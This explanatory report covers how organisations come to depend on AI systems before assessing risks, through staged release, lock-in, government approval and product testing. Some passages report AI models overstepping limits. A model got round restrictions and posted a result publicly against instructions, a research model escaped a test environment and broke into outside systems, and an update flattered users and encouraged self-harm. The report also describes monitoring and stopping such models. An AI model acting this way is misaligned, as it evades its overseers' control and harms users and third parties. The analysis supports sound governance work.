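# How AI systems become depended on before their risks are assessed

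## The stages from demonstration to dependency, and why their order matters

Most organisations come to rely on an AI system gradually. A company trains a model and shows what it can do. Other companies build the model into their software, and offices buy that software or find the new feature already switched on in software they own. Staff get used to it, and eventually the work cannot go on without it. This process can take a few months. At some point during it, someone should carry out a risk assessment, which is a documented judgement of what harm the system could do in a given use, how likely that harm is, and whether it is acceptable. Often this happens only after people already rely on the system, when a bad result is hard to act on.

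Several organisations share the work. The *developer* trains a model and controls access to it. The *integrator* builds someone else's model into a product. The *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. A developer that sells its own chat product also does the integrator's job.

### Seven stages, followed through one tool

The stages are demonstration, API, product feature, connection to data, purchase, routine work and dependency. They are easier to tell apart with an invented example, in which the housing office of a mid-sized city ends up using a model that summarises long documents.

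The developer demonstrates the model by having it reduce a ninety-page report, chosen by the developer, to one page. The developer then opens an API, which lets other software send requests to a model running on the developer's machines, and programmers at a few hundred firms try it. One of those firms makes case-management software for local government. The firm adds a "Summarise" button and makes decisions the housing office will never hear about, such as what standing instructions the model receives and how much of a long file the button sends.

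At first the button works only on the document open on the screen. Then the integrator offers to connect it to the whole case file, including medical letters and old emails, and an administrator at the housing office ticks the box. The contract comes up for renewal in the spring, and by then the summariser is in a more expensive tier. The purchasing officer compares prices and security certificates and signs, though nobody has tried the tool on a sample of, say, fifty of the office's own files.

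In the first month, twelve caseworkers use the tool's summaries to refresh their memory before a phone call. By the summer most of the office does, and some paste the summary into the letter that tells a tenant the outcome of an appeal. No manager decided on this wider use. The office then leaves two vacancies unfilled, because files take half the time they used to, and it promises tenants faster answers. New staff never learn to work through a full file. If the tool were removed, appeals would be running late within two days. It has become a *dependency*, meaning a system whose removal would stop or seriously damage work that has no ready substitute.

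Suppose the tool sometimes leaves out a medical letter. This hardly matters when staff use the tool to prepare for a phone call, since the tenant will mention the illness, but when they use it to write a decision letter, somebody could lose a flat. The flaw was there from the start, but its consequences changed at a stage when nobody was making a decision about the tool, and the people whose choices had made the flaw possible had long since moved on.

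| Stage | Who decides | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Developer | Training data, internal test results | Who will use the model, and for what |
| API | Developer, and each integrator that signs up | Volume of requests, some signs of misuse | What happens to an answer after it leaves |
| Product feature | Integrator | Its own instructions, filters and tests | The model's training; customers' real files |
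| Connection to data | Integrator and the deployer's administrator | Which records the tool may open | What the tool does with unusual records |
| Purchase | Deployer's buyer | Price, contract, the seller's documents | How staff will use the tool in six months |
| Routine work | Users and their managers | Whether a summary reads well | What a summary left out, unless they read the file |
| Dependency | Usually nobody | Staffing and backlogs | How much work would stop, until an outage |

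The order varies. Staff often start using a tool on private accounts before anyone buys it, and many offices connect their data only after the purchase. Regulators do not appear in the table because most of these steps require no permission. A regulator can set conditions beforehand and demand documents afterwards, and it sees roughly what the law makes firms report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same lack of information across the industry: developers know which safety problems came up in training and how their models performed on internal tests, but they keep much of this undisclosed, and developers and deployers share information only in fragments.

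### A model, a product and a use

When people say that an AI system has been tested, they may mean the model, the product or the use. The *model* is the trained network. The *product* is the model together with the instructions, search functions, filters and screens around it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window and web access. The *use* is the product as particular people use it for a particular purpose, with whatever checks they apply.

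Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the behaviour people encounter as B = f(M, S, C). The behaviour B depends on the model M, the software S around it, and the context C, which covers the users, the task and the supervision. A test of M establishes B only if S and C are fixed or make no difference. In their hypothetical example, two clinics use the same model in ways that no test of the model alone could distinguish. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

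A model can perform differently in a product than through its API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat website, with five runs each way. Across nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. That gap is modest, but the average hides differences that would matter to a buyer. One benchmark presents a personal dispute, then the same dispute with right and wrong swapped, and measures how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on it in the chat product. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat product (90.8%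 to 93.9%), so anyone who chose between them on API scores would have picked the more biased product.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the product used exactly the same copy of each model, so part of the gap may come from the model and not from the product around it. Buyers cannot confirm this either, so the warning still applies to them. Adding leaked or publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions barely narrowed the accuracy gap, from a mean absolute difference of 6.5 points to 6.4. Outsiders therefore cannot test a product simply by imitating it through the API.

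The gap between exam scores and actual use is even wider. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK had to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Some had a language model to help them (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Models of this kind get nearly perfect marks in medical licensing exams, yet Bean and colleagues concluded that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement. They also read thirty of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants had often given the model incomplete or wrong information, and the models had sometimes misled them. All three models are now old, and current ones may be much better at asking about missing symptoms, but finding out would take another trial with real people.

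Safeguards do not carry over reliably from one model to another. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instruction, which was meant to make them show users what to check. Raters scored the transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced each one. The instruction raised one model's score to the top of the scale and made no difference to another's. When an integrator replaces the model in a product it has already tested, the earlier tests therefore no longer fully cover that product.

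For the summariser, a good score on condensing news articles is a finding about the model, while a test that the button never shows one tenant's file to another is about the product. Whether caseworkers notice a missing medical letter depends on how the product is used, and only the housing office can test that. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that integrators test for safety before release, but mostly in the uses they expect. Such tests can miss what happens when the product interacts with systems the integrator does not control. A failed test is probably more informative to the deployer than a passed one. For example, if a model invents facts in every third summary, the office has little need to run its own trial.

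### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology's harm, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know what it will do. By the time the need for change is apparent, he wrote, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018).

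A technology becomes harder to control partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in keeping the technology also form and obstruct control. The manager who reported two unfilled posts as a saving, for example, now has a reason to defend the summariser.

The dilemma can still hold when a developer runs a model on its own machines and can change it overnight for every customer. The housing office cannot correct the model itself, and it may not want a correction that alters every summary in the middle of the week. Bengio and colleagues observe that fixing problems after deployment disrupts operations, and that current measures for doing so have limited effect.

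The other half of the dilemma looks weaker in this setting. Collingridge was writing about a technology's effects on a whole society, which are hard to foresee, but the effects of one tool in one office often are not. Two people comparing fifty summaries with fifty files would have found the missing letters in a couple of days, before the contract was signed. Much of the ignorance at the early stages exists because nobody has looked, which is why the order of the stages matters in practice. Good evidence about a use becomes available once the tool can read real files. Stopping gets harder after purchase, and harder again once deadlines and staffing depend on the tool. The time to assess the use is after that evidence becomes available and before stopping gets harder, and this period can be short.

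### Switching costs and lock-in

Economists explain more exactly why change gets expensive. A *switching cost* is whatever a buyer must spend, in money, time and risk, to move to another supplier, on top of the new supplier's price. *Lock-in* is the situation in which this cost exceeds what the buyer would gain by moving. A buyer who plans some years ahead will switch only if

yearly gain × number of years > switching cost.

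Suppose the housing office pays $40,000 a year and a rival offers an equally good tool for $25,000. Switching would save the office $45,000 over three years, but if retraining, testing and a slow first month would cost $60,000, it will keep its current tool. The current supplier could even raise its price to $45,000 a year before switching would save the office money. This is also why suppliers can afford to charge low prices at first.

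The same calculation applies to safety. Suppose the rival charges the same price but leaves out fewer letters, and the office estimates that the extra omissions cost it $15,000 a year. Switching would again save $45,000 over three years, which is less than it would cost, so the office keeps a tool it knows is worse. Had it known this before the first purchase, when there was almost no switching cost, it would have chosen the rival. Once locked in, a deployer that counts only its own costs will not switch until the harm to it exceeds the cost of switching, and it may never count harm that falls on tenants.

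Some of the work of replacing part of an AI system comes from dependencies nobody has written down. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes undeclared couplings between components, such as a prompt that relies on one model's output format or a search index that works only with the model that encoded its documents. After a replacement, these parts may keep running but give worse results, so somebody has to test for the decline. Large organizations have trouble with replacement too, as the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's Claude shows.

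Lock-in and dependency are different. An office that can switch between two interchangeable suppliers may still depend on the summaries they provide, and a long contract can lock an office in to a tool that nobody opens. Changing the integrator may also achieve less than it seems to, because the rival's product may send its requests to the same developer. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie a great many products.

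### How fast use grows, and the governance gap

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026. That is a third more than in late February, when it had 900 million, according to CTV News.

Meta's Muse went through several stages almost at once. Muse is a personal agent, a program that does tasks such as sending email, booking travel and shopping for its user, and Meta released it on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Purchases exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. These are Meta's own figures,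 given to investors, and daily use is not yet dependency, since most of these people could still book their own flights. Even so, within six weeks about 2.5 million people were using Muse daily, and it can spend their money.

The governance gap arises because use of an AI system grows continuously, while assessment happens at fixed points or not at all. These points include a release, a purchase, an annual review, or the deadline that the US government set its agencies for high-impact uses. Between them, people expand the system's use through small decisions, without being asked to assess anything. The gap at any date is the difference between how the system is used and the last use that somebody assessed.

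If the housing office had assessed its summariser at purchase, the assessment would have covered twelve caseworkers using it to prepare for phone calls. By the summer, the number of users and the purpose had both changed. The model may have changed too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers make many updates silently, so evaluators can't assume that even a named model stays the same. A sound assessment at purchase could therefore have been out of date by the summer, and an annual review would find this out up to a year late. The office could have set conditions for reassessment in advance, for instance that any use of summaries in decision letters requires a new assessment. That condition would have applied on the day the first caseworker wanted to paste a summary into a letter, provided that somebody was watching for it.

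## Releasing a model in stages

The developer has the first chance to hold a model back. While the model runs only inside the company, no integrator has built a product on it and no office has left a post unfilled because of it, so a delay costs the developer money but disrupts hardly anyone else. In a *staged release*, the developer gives access in stages and looks for problems at each one before letting a larger group in. There should be a *gate* between stages, a point at which a system may not move on until it meets stated conditions and a named person agrees. A release has no gates if the developer widens access on dates fixed in advance, whatever it finds.

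### Six degrees of access

Access to a model is narrowest when only the developer's staff can use it. It is widest when the developer publishes the *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, which lets anyone with powerful enough computers run a copy.

| Choice | Who uses the model | What the developer can observe | Can it take access back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Every request and action; it can also ask the person involved | Yes, at once, but it cannot undo what the model has already done |
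| Selected testers | A few outside specialists | The tests they run and the faults they report | Yes, and nobody's daily work stops |
| Limited preview | Named organisations, for their own work | Requests, as far as the contract allows, and partners' reports | Yes, but partners lose a tool |
| API | Integrators and other programmers | Requests and answers, but not the product around them | Yes, but products built on the model fail |
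| General release | Anyone with an account | Use at full scale, including misuse and complaints | Yes, but it disrupts everyone at once |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Download counts, and whatever users choose to publish | No |

Internal use already carries risk because staff give the model real tools and data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, it got round restrictions where earlier models had stopped, and the company's tests had not covered this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged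 the ones they missed to be of low severity. Pausing access did not undo the effects of a result the model had posted on a public site, despite instructions to report only inside the company. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it.

Outside testers and preview partners tend to find different faults. Testers try to make the model fail, for instance by attacking its safeguards, while preview partners use it for their own work and run into everyday problems, such as a file format that the model misreads.

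With an API or a general release, the developer can replace the model for everyone, because every copy runs under its control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given this as a reason for postponing the company's open model, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay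 of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

The last check before releasing open weights therefore has to be stricter than the earlier ones. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that many safety procedures assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use and undo a release, all of which become impossible once the weights are published. They recommend that developers act on warning signs in pre-release tests at a lower level of capability than they would for a closed model. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, helped write the framework, so support for a stricter standard isn't limited to firms that keep their models closed.

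A developer can also offer a model through an API for some months before publishing its weights. This is one of the approaches that Casper and colleagues want researchers to develop. Such a trial would show how people use the model, but it would miss a danger specific to open weights. People with a copy can switch off its filters and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and they have already made thousands of modified text models this way. Testers would need to attack a retrained copy as well as the original.

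### From GPT-2 to controlled access

"Staged release" once had a fairly exact meaning. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, for disinformation and spam, so it released four versions over nine months, smallest first. The February version had 124 million parameters, or individual weights. In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million, along with sample texts from all four sizes so that researchers could practise detecting them. It released the 774-million version in August with a report on what it had learned so far, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

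None of these releases could be undone. The protection came from holding back the strongest version while outsiders studied weaker ones, so the method depended on being able to learn something about the large model from the small ones.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and offered access through an API. The researcher Toby Shevlane later called this kind of arrangement *structured access*. The developer controls the interface through which people use the model, decides who may use it, for what and how much, and can cut them off. At first OpenAI also reviewed products built on GPT-3 before their makers could release them to the public. The company has since explained its change of approach in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. It had withheld GPT-2 because it expected AI to become transformative at a single moment. It now expects a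 series of increasingly useful systems and can learn from each by putting it into use, an approach it calls "iterative deployment".

The term "staged release" became imprecise once developers stopped publishing their best weights, and it can now mean any limited launch. A developer might give access to a few customers first, or give everyone access but leave out *fine-tuning*, which is further training of the model on a customer's own examples. It might withhold the tools that let the model act on its own, or carry out a canary release, sending a new version to a small share of users first. These measures address different risks. Leaving out fine-tuning makes it harder to remove safeguards, while a canary release mostly catches faults that show up quickly in ordinary use. A buyer learns little from the announcement of a staged release unless the developer also states what it withheld, for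 how long, and which findings would have stopped the next step.

### The Claude Mythos preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what the model could do to other people's software. It had found thousands of *zero-day vulnerabilities*, security flaws that the makers of the software do not yet know about. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and tests, that it made this decision because of the large increase in capabilities.

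Access went instead to organisations that could repair the flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud services, at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one). Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On Amazon's service, the model ran in one US region and only organisations on an approved list could use it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

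Anthropic restricted access to this preview mainly to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Whether it was safe to widen access therefore depended on how many flaws the partners had repaired and whether people had installed the repairs, which cannot be determined by testing the model. Developers usually restrict access to find faults in the model itself, and Anthropic also intended to use its findings from the preview when releasing later models.

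Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the group in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It then limited the successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, to vetted organisations too, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The limited stage has become a lasting arrangement for this line of models.

Anthropic's formal rules had not required any of this. The company said its decision against general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it must do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic chose caution, but it could have used the same discretion to release the model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi supports the restriction, arguing that open access would have given attackers flaws in nearly all major software. He also asks who will decide when a wider group may have the model,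 a decision that Anthropic's published plans for the preview left to the company itself.

Use inside the company was much less restrained. Anthropic reported in a separate risk assessment that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks in which the model acts on its own. A developer whose engineers rely on a model every day may find it harder to conclude that they should stop using it, and they can come to rely on it before anyone outside the company has access.

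### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI tightened these requirements after a research model escaped from a test environment in July and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

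A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the reviews in more detail. During research, the model works in closed environments without live internet access. Once staff use it in their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before staff start using the model this way, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect when it doesn't. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.

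Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and attacks the model with an automated system. Outside parties test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts that monitoring raised while staff were using the model, so evidence from that stage informs the decision on release.

OpenAI wants some of this evidence to take the form of a *safety case*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. A safety case for staff use might begin with the claim that the model will not leak source code. It would then give the reasons for believing this, such as test results, the share of planted leaks that monitors caught, and the time needed to stop a job. A reviewer can then challenge each reason separately, which is hard to do with a general assurance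 that the model passed its tests. Safety cases are still mostly an ambition. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and has written its first guidelines for training runs.

The final decision stays inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The people who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue, so it is reasonable to ask whether they ever block a release.

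AI developers do sometimes hold models back over safety concerns, at least for a time. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had done so for that reason. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked to meet its safety standards. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

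The September incident also shows how long it can take to stop a model. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the job ran on for two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. Most of the delay came before the order to stop, while people were working out what had happened. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the system automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. With other kinds of misbehaviour, the main delay may still be the time people take to decide to stop the model.

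Astra's eventual release was quick. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as the company's first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI opened it to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API programmers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that this head start was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days are enough to catch an obvious gap in a filter, but few large companies can find a serious flaw, fix it and test the fix in that time. OpenAI also restricted the strongest hacking functions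 to a small group of trusted testers, which probably protected more people than the head start did.

### Access and approval by governments

Governments have begun to add their own controls on releases. In an executive order of June 2026, the US administration called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, it told customers that this followed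 "the US government's approval". Even if the framework is voluntary, developers have a strong reason to cooperate before release because they could lose a model afterwards.

Outsiders cannot judge how good the government's AI testing framework is because they don't know which tests the government runs or which result would lead it to object. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Thirty days should be long enough for specialists to check a model for known dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but it is too short to learn what integrators will build with the model.

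The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it is one of three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law by early December. The chief difference is that when officials are slow or undecided, a developer can release the model under a voluntary framework but has to wait under an approval rule. That gives the developer a reason to submit good evidence early, but it also means that an understaffed regulator would cause delays for everyone. The developer's own staff would still be using the model before it was approved, so the rule would leave the risks of internal use largely to the company.

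### An early GPT-4 in Bing

Requiring approval before release protects people only if no model can reach them without it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board whose job was to approve new models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about a test of Microsoft's search engine Bing in India in late 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that the test version contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first, and that after the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

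Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected this, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed these tests, which involved real users, beforehand. The claim that the board later did not act rests on Kokotajlo's second-hand account.

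Microsoft had the model and a product with users, so it could start a test whether or not the board had met. A developer can make that harder by letting only the person who approves the release switch the model on for outside users. The developer also has to count small trials as releases. Even in a test on a small share of one country's traffic, the people whose searches the model answers are already using it, though an engineer may see the test as preparation for a release.

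### Faults that testers can trigger, and uses they never try

Widening access in steps is a sound way to find rare faults, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a fault appears on average once in every 10,000 uses of a certain kind. If a group of testers makes *n* such uses, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs about once in 10,000 uses, the chance of it appearing at least once is about 10% in 1,000 uses and about 95% in 30,000. A few testers will probably miss such a fault, but it is likely to appear in a preview with more users, while the number of people it can hurt is still small. Someone also has to notice it, which is easier when a program crashes than when a summary leaves something out.

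The formula counts only uses of the kind that triggers the fault. If every partner in a preview is looking for security flaws, none of them summarises housing files. *n* for housing files is then zero, and so is the chance of discovering that the model drops medical letters, however long the preview lasts and however many such partners join. This limits every version of staged release, because integrators invent many of the uses after the API opens. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and adds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

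A developer can reduce the problem by choosing varied testers, such as a council and a clinic as well as software firms. It can also bring back something like the early GPT-3 rule and review products before launch if they affect people's housing, benefits or medical care. No developer could review every small program that uses its API, so for other uses the integrator and the deployer have to do the testing themselves. The housing office could at least ask its supplier what kinds of work the developer's preview had covered, and treat everything else as untested.

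### Competitors and privileged testers

Critics doubt that staged release is worth the trouble, and their doubts are fair when a new model is only a small improvement. They argue that most new models are only slightly stronger than those already on sale, so a person whom one developer turns away can do nearly the same thing with another model. They also argue that a developer with excellent tests and safeguards would learn little from a cautious start. But no developer has such tests, as OpenAI found when its own staff ran into failures that its evaluations had missed. The critics' doubts also apply less to Mythos Preview, which was not a small improvement.

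Some people suspect that withholding a model is a sales technique. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, when OpenAI promoted the model's abilities while withholding it as too dangerous. The comparison is fair as far as publicity goes, and Anthropic may well have welcomed the attention. But the evidence of danger differed, because OpenAI was predicting how people might misuse GPT-2, whereas Mythos Preview had already found flaws in software that people were running.

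Competition is a more serious difficulty. When Anthropic announced the preview, Logan Graham, who leads its testing for dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI released one in less than five months. Competition also makes developers reluctant to make binding commitments. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause the training of models it could not control.

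Defenders still benefit from a head start after a rival releases its own model. The Glasswing partners had almost five months to repair software before Astra appeared. Competitors also sometimes copy each other's precautions, and OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking functions in much the same way. A legal requirement could hold American developers to a common minimum, but it would have less effect on open-weight models from elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that these trail the best closed models by six to 12 months, so a limited preview gives defenders months of protection, probably not years.

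Selected testers also gain an advantage over everyone else. A bank in the Mythos preview could search its systems for flaws with a tool that a smaller bank could not buy, and the large technology companies among the partners learned early what the next generation of models could do. Anthropic argues that repairs to widely used software protect people who never had access, and its donations and places for open-source maintainers give that argument some support. The argument does not cover software that a small organisation wrote for itself, because no partner will be checking it. Developers could address more of the objection by publishing their admission criteria, reserving places for smaller organisations, and limiting partners to the defensive work that justified their early access.

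## Building the model into a product

The integrator has to test the uses that nobody tried in the developer's preview. It is the first organisation to know roughly what the model will be used for, and before launch it can still change the product without disrupting anyone's work.

### What the integrator adds

An integrator usually turns a model into a product by writing standing instructions, giving the model documents to draw on, filtering its inputs and outputs, and designing a user interface. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats the instructions, documents and filters as separate components that need their own tests. Each of these could cause the housing office's summariser to leave out the medical letter in a different way.

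The instructions might limit every summary to 200 words. That works for a short file, but the model has to leave something out of a long one, so the integrator should test the limit on the longest files it can get.

Very long files usually require *retrieval*, in which software cuts the documents into passages, searches for those that seem relevant, and sends only these to the model. If the search misses a hospital's letter, the model can't summarise it. The integrator can test the search separately by taking fifty files that contain such a letter and counting how often the search finds it. The integrator will have to repeat this test from time to time because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the document collection can change while the model stays the same. For example, if a council starts scanning its paper post, its summaries could get worse even though the product hasn't changed.

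A filter that removes sensitive personal details to prevent leaks may delete the diagnosis that an appeal depends on, so testers have to count what it wrongly removes as well as what it wrongly lets through. If each sentence of a summary links to the page it came from, a caseworker can check it in seconds. A "Copy to letter" button encourages the most dangerous use, which is putting the summary straight into a letter. The integrator has to watch some caseworkers at work to see whether they click the links or the button.

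Testing the finished product as a whole shows what users will get, but it can hide faults in its components. IMDA gives the example of a product that answers correctly even though its search returned irrelevant documents. The answer may have come from the model's training data, and if so, the product will fail on the next question whose answer exists only in the customer's files. Testers find such faults by examining one component alone, or by removing it and comparing the results.

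Singapore has also piloted this kind of testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the pilot, which the foundation and its parent, IMDA, began in 2025. It accepted only applications that were already live or about to go live, and required an outside firm to test them. The pilot matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms.

### From a defined use to the first users

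The work should start where mistakes do the least harm. First, the integrator defines the use narrowly enough that someone could tell whether a given case falls within it. For example, a team can test "reminding a caseworker of a file before a phone call, and not for decision letters", but "summarising housing files" is too broad.

Next the integrator lists who could be harmed, how badly, and how anyone would find out. Caseworkers and tenants' advisers will probably think of harms that programmers miss. The integrator then sets a threshold for each harm. IMDA advises doing this before the tests, so that nobody changes the threshold after seeing the results. Where harm would be severe or irreversible, the guide recommends a limit that the product must meet however good its average result. For other harms, the integrator can compare the product with a person doing the same job, a rival product,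 its own previous version or the bare model. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe, but even one failure on a high-stakes matter calls for an investigation, whatever the overall score.

*Offline* tests come third: the team runs the product on stored cases, with no users involved, and compares each result with a good answer prepared in advance. Two measures matter for summaries: *precision*, the share of statements that are accurate, and *completeness*, the share of necessary facts included. If a file contains ten necessary facts and the summary gives eight of them correctly and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its completeness is 80%. The summariser needs a strict threshold for completeness because a caseworker cannot ask about a letter she doesn't know exists, whereas a user of a question-answering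 tool can ask again when an answer is incomplete. Integrators often use another language model to mark the results. IMDA warns that these models can favour longer answers and mark the same answer differently on different runs, and it wants human experts to check a sample.

*Parallel running* then tests the product on real work. The product receives copies of live requests, and only the testers see its answers. With a council's permission, the integrator could have the product summarise each file a caseworker is reading and compare the summary with the caseworker's own notes. This exposes the product to badly scanned letters and forty-page email chains that no one would have thought to put in a test set. The team must disable anything that sends a message or changes a record, so that the test has no real consequences. Parallel running cannot show how people respond to the product, because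 caseworkers never see the summaries and so have no chance to trust them or paste them into letters.

An integrator can release the product to a few users first and then widen access in steps, with conditions for each step. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sequence, developed with Swedish companies and public agencies. Teams set a threshold for each step in advance, but they treat it as provisional and give the most weight to evidence from actual use.

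Throughout, the integrator needs to be able to restore an earlier version of the product. If the instructions and the search index have also changed, restoring only the old model creates a combination that nobody has tested. It is safer to store all the parts together as one numbered release, name the person who can order a return to it, and rehearse the return before launch.

### The arithmetic of a canary release

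A clean test proves less than it appears to. Setting the chance of seeing no fault in *n* independent uses, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for the fault's probability *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n.

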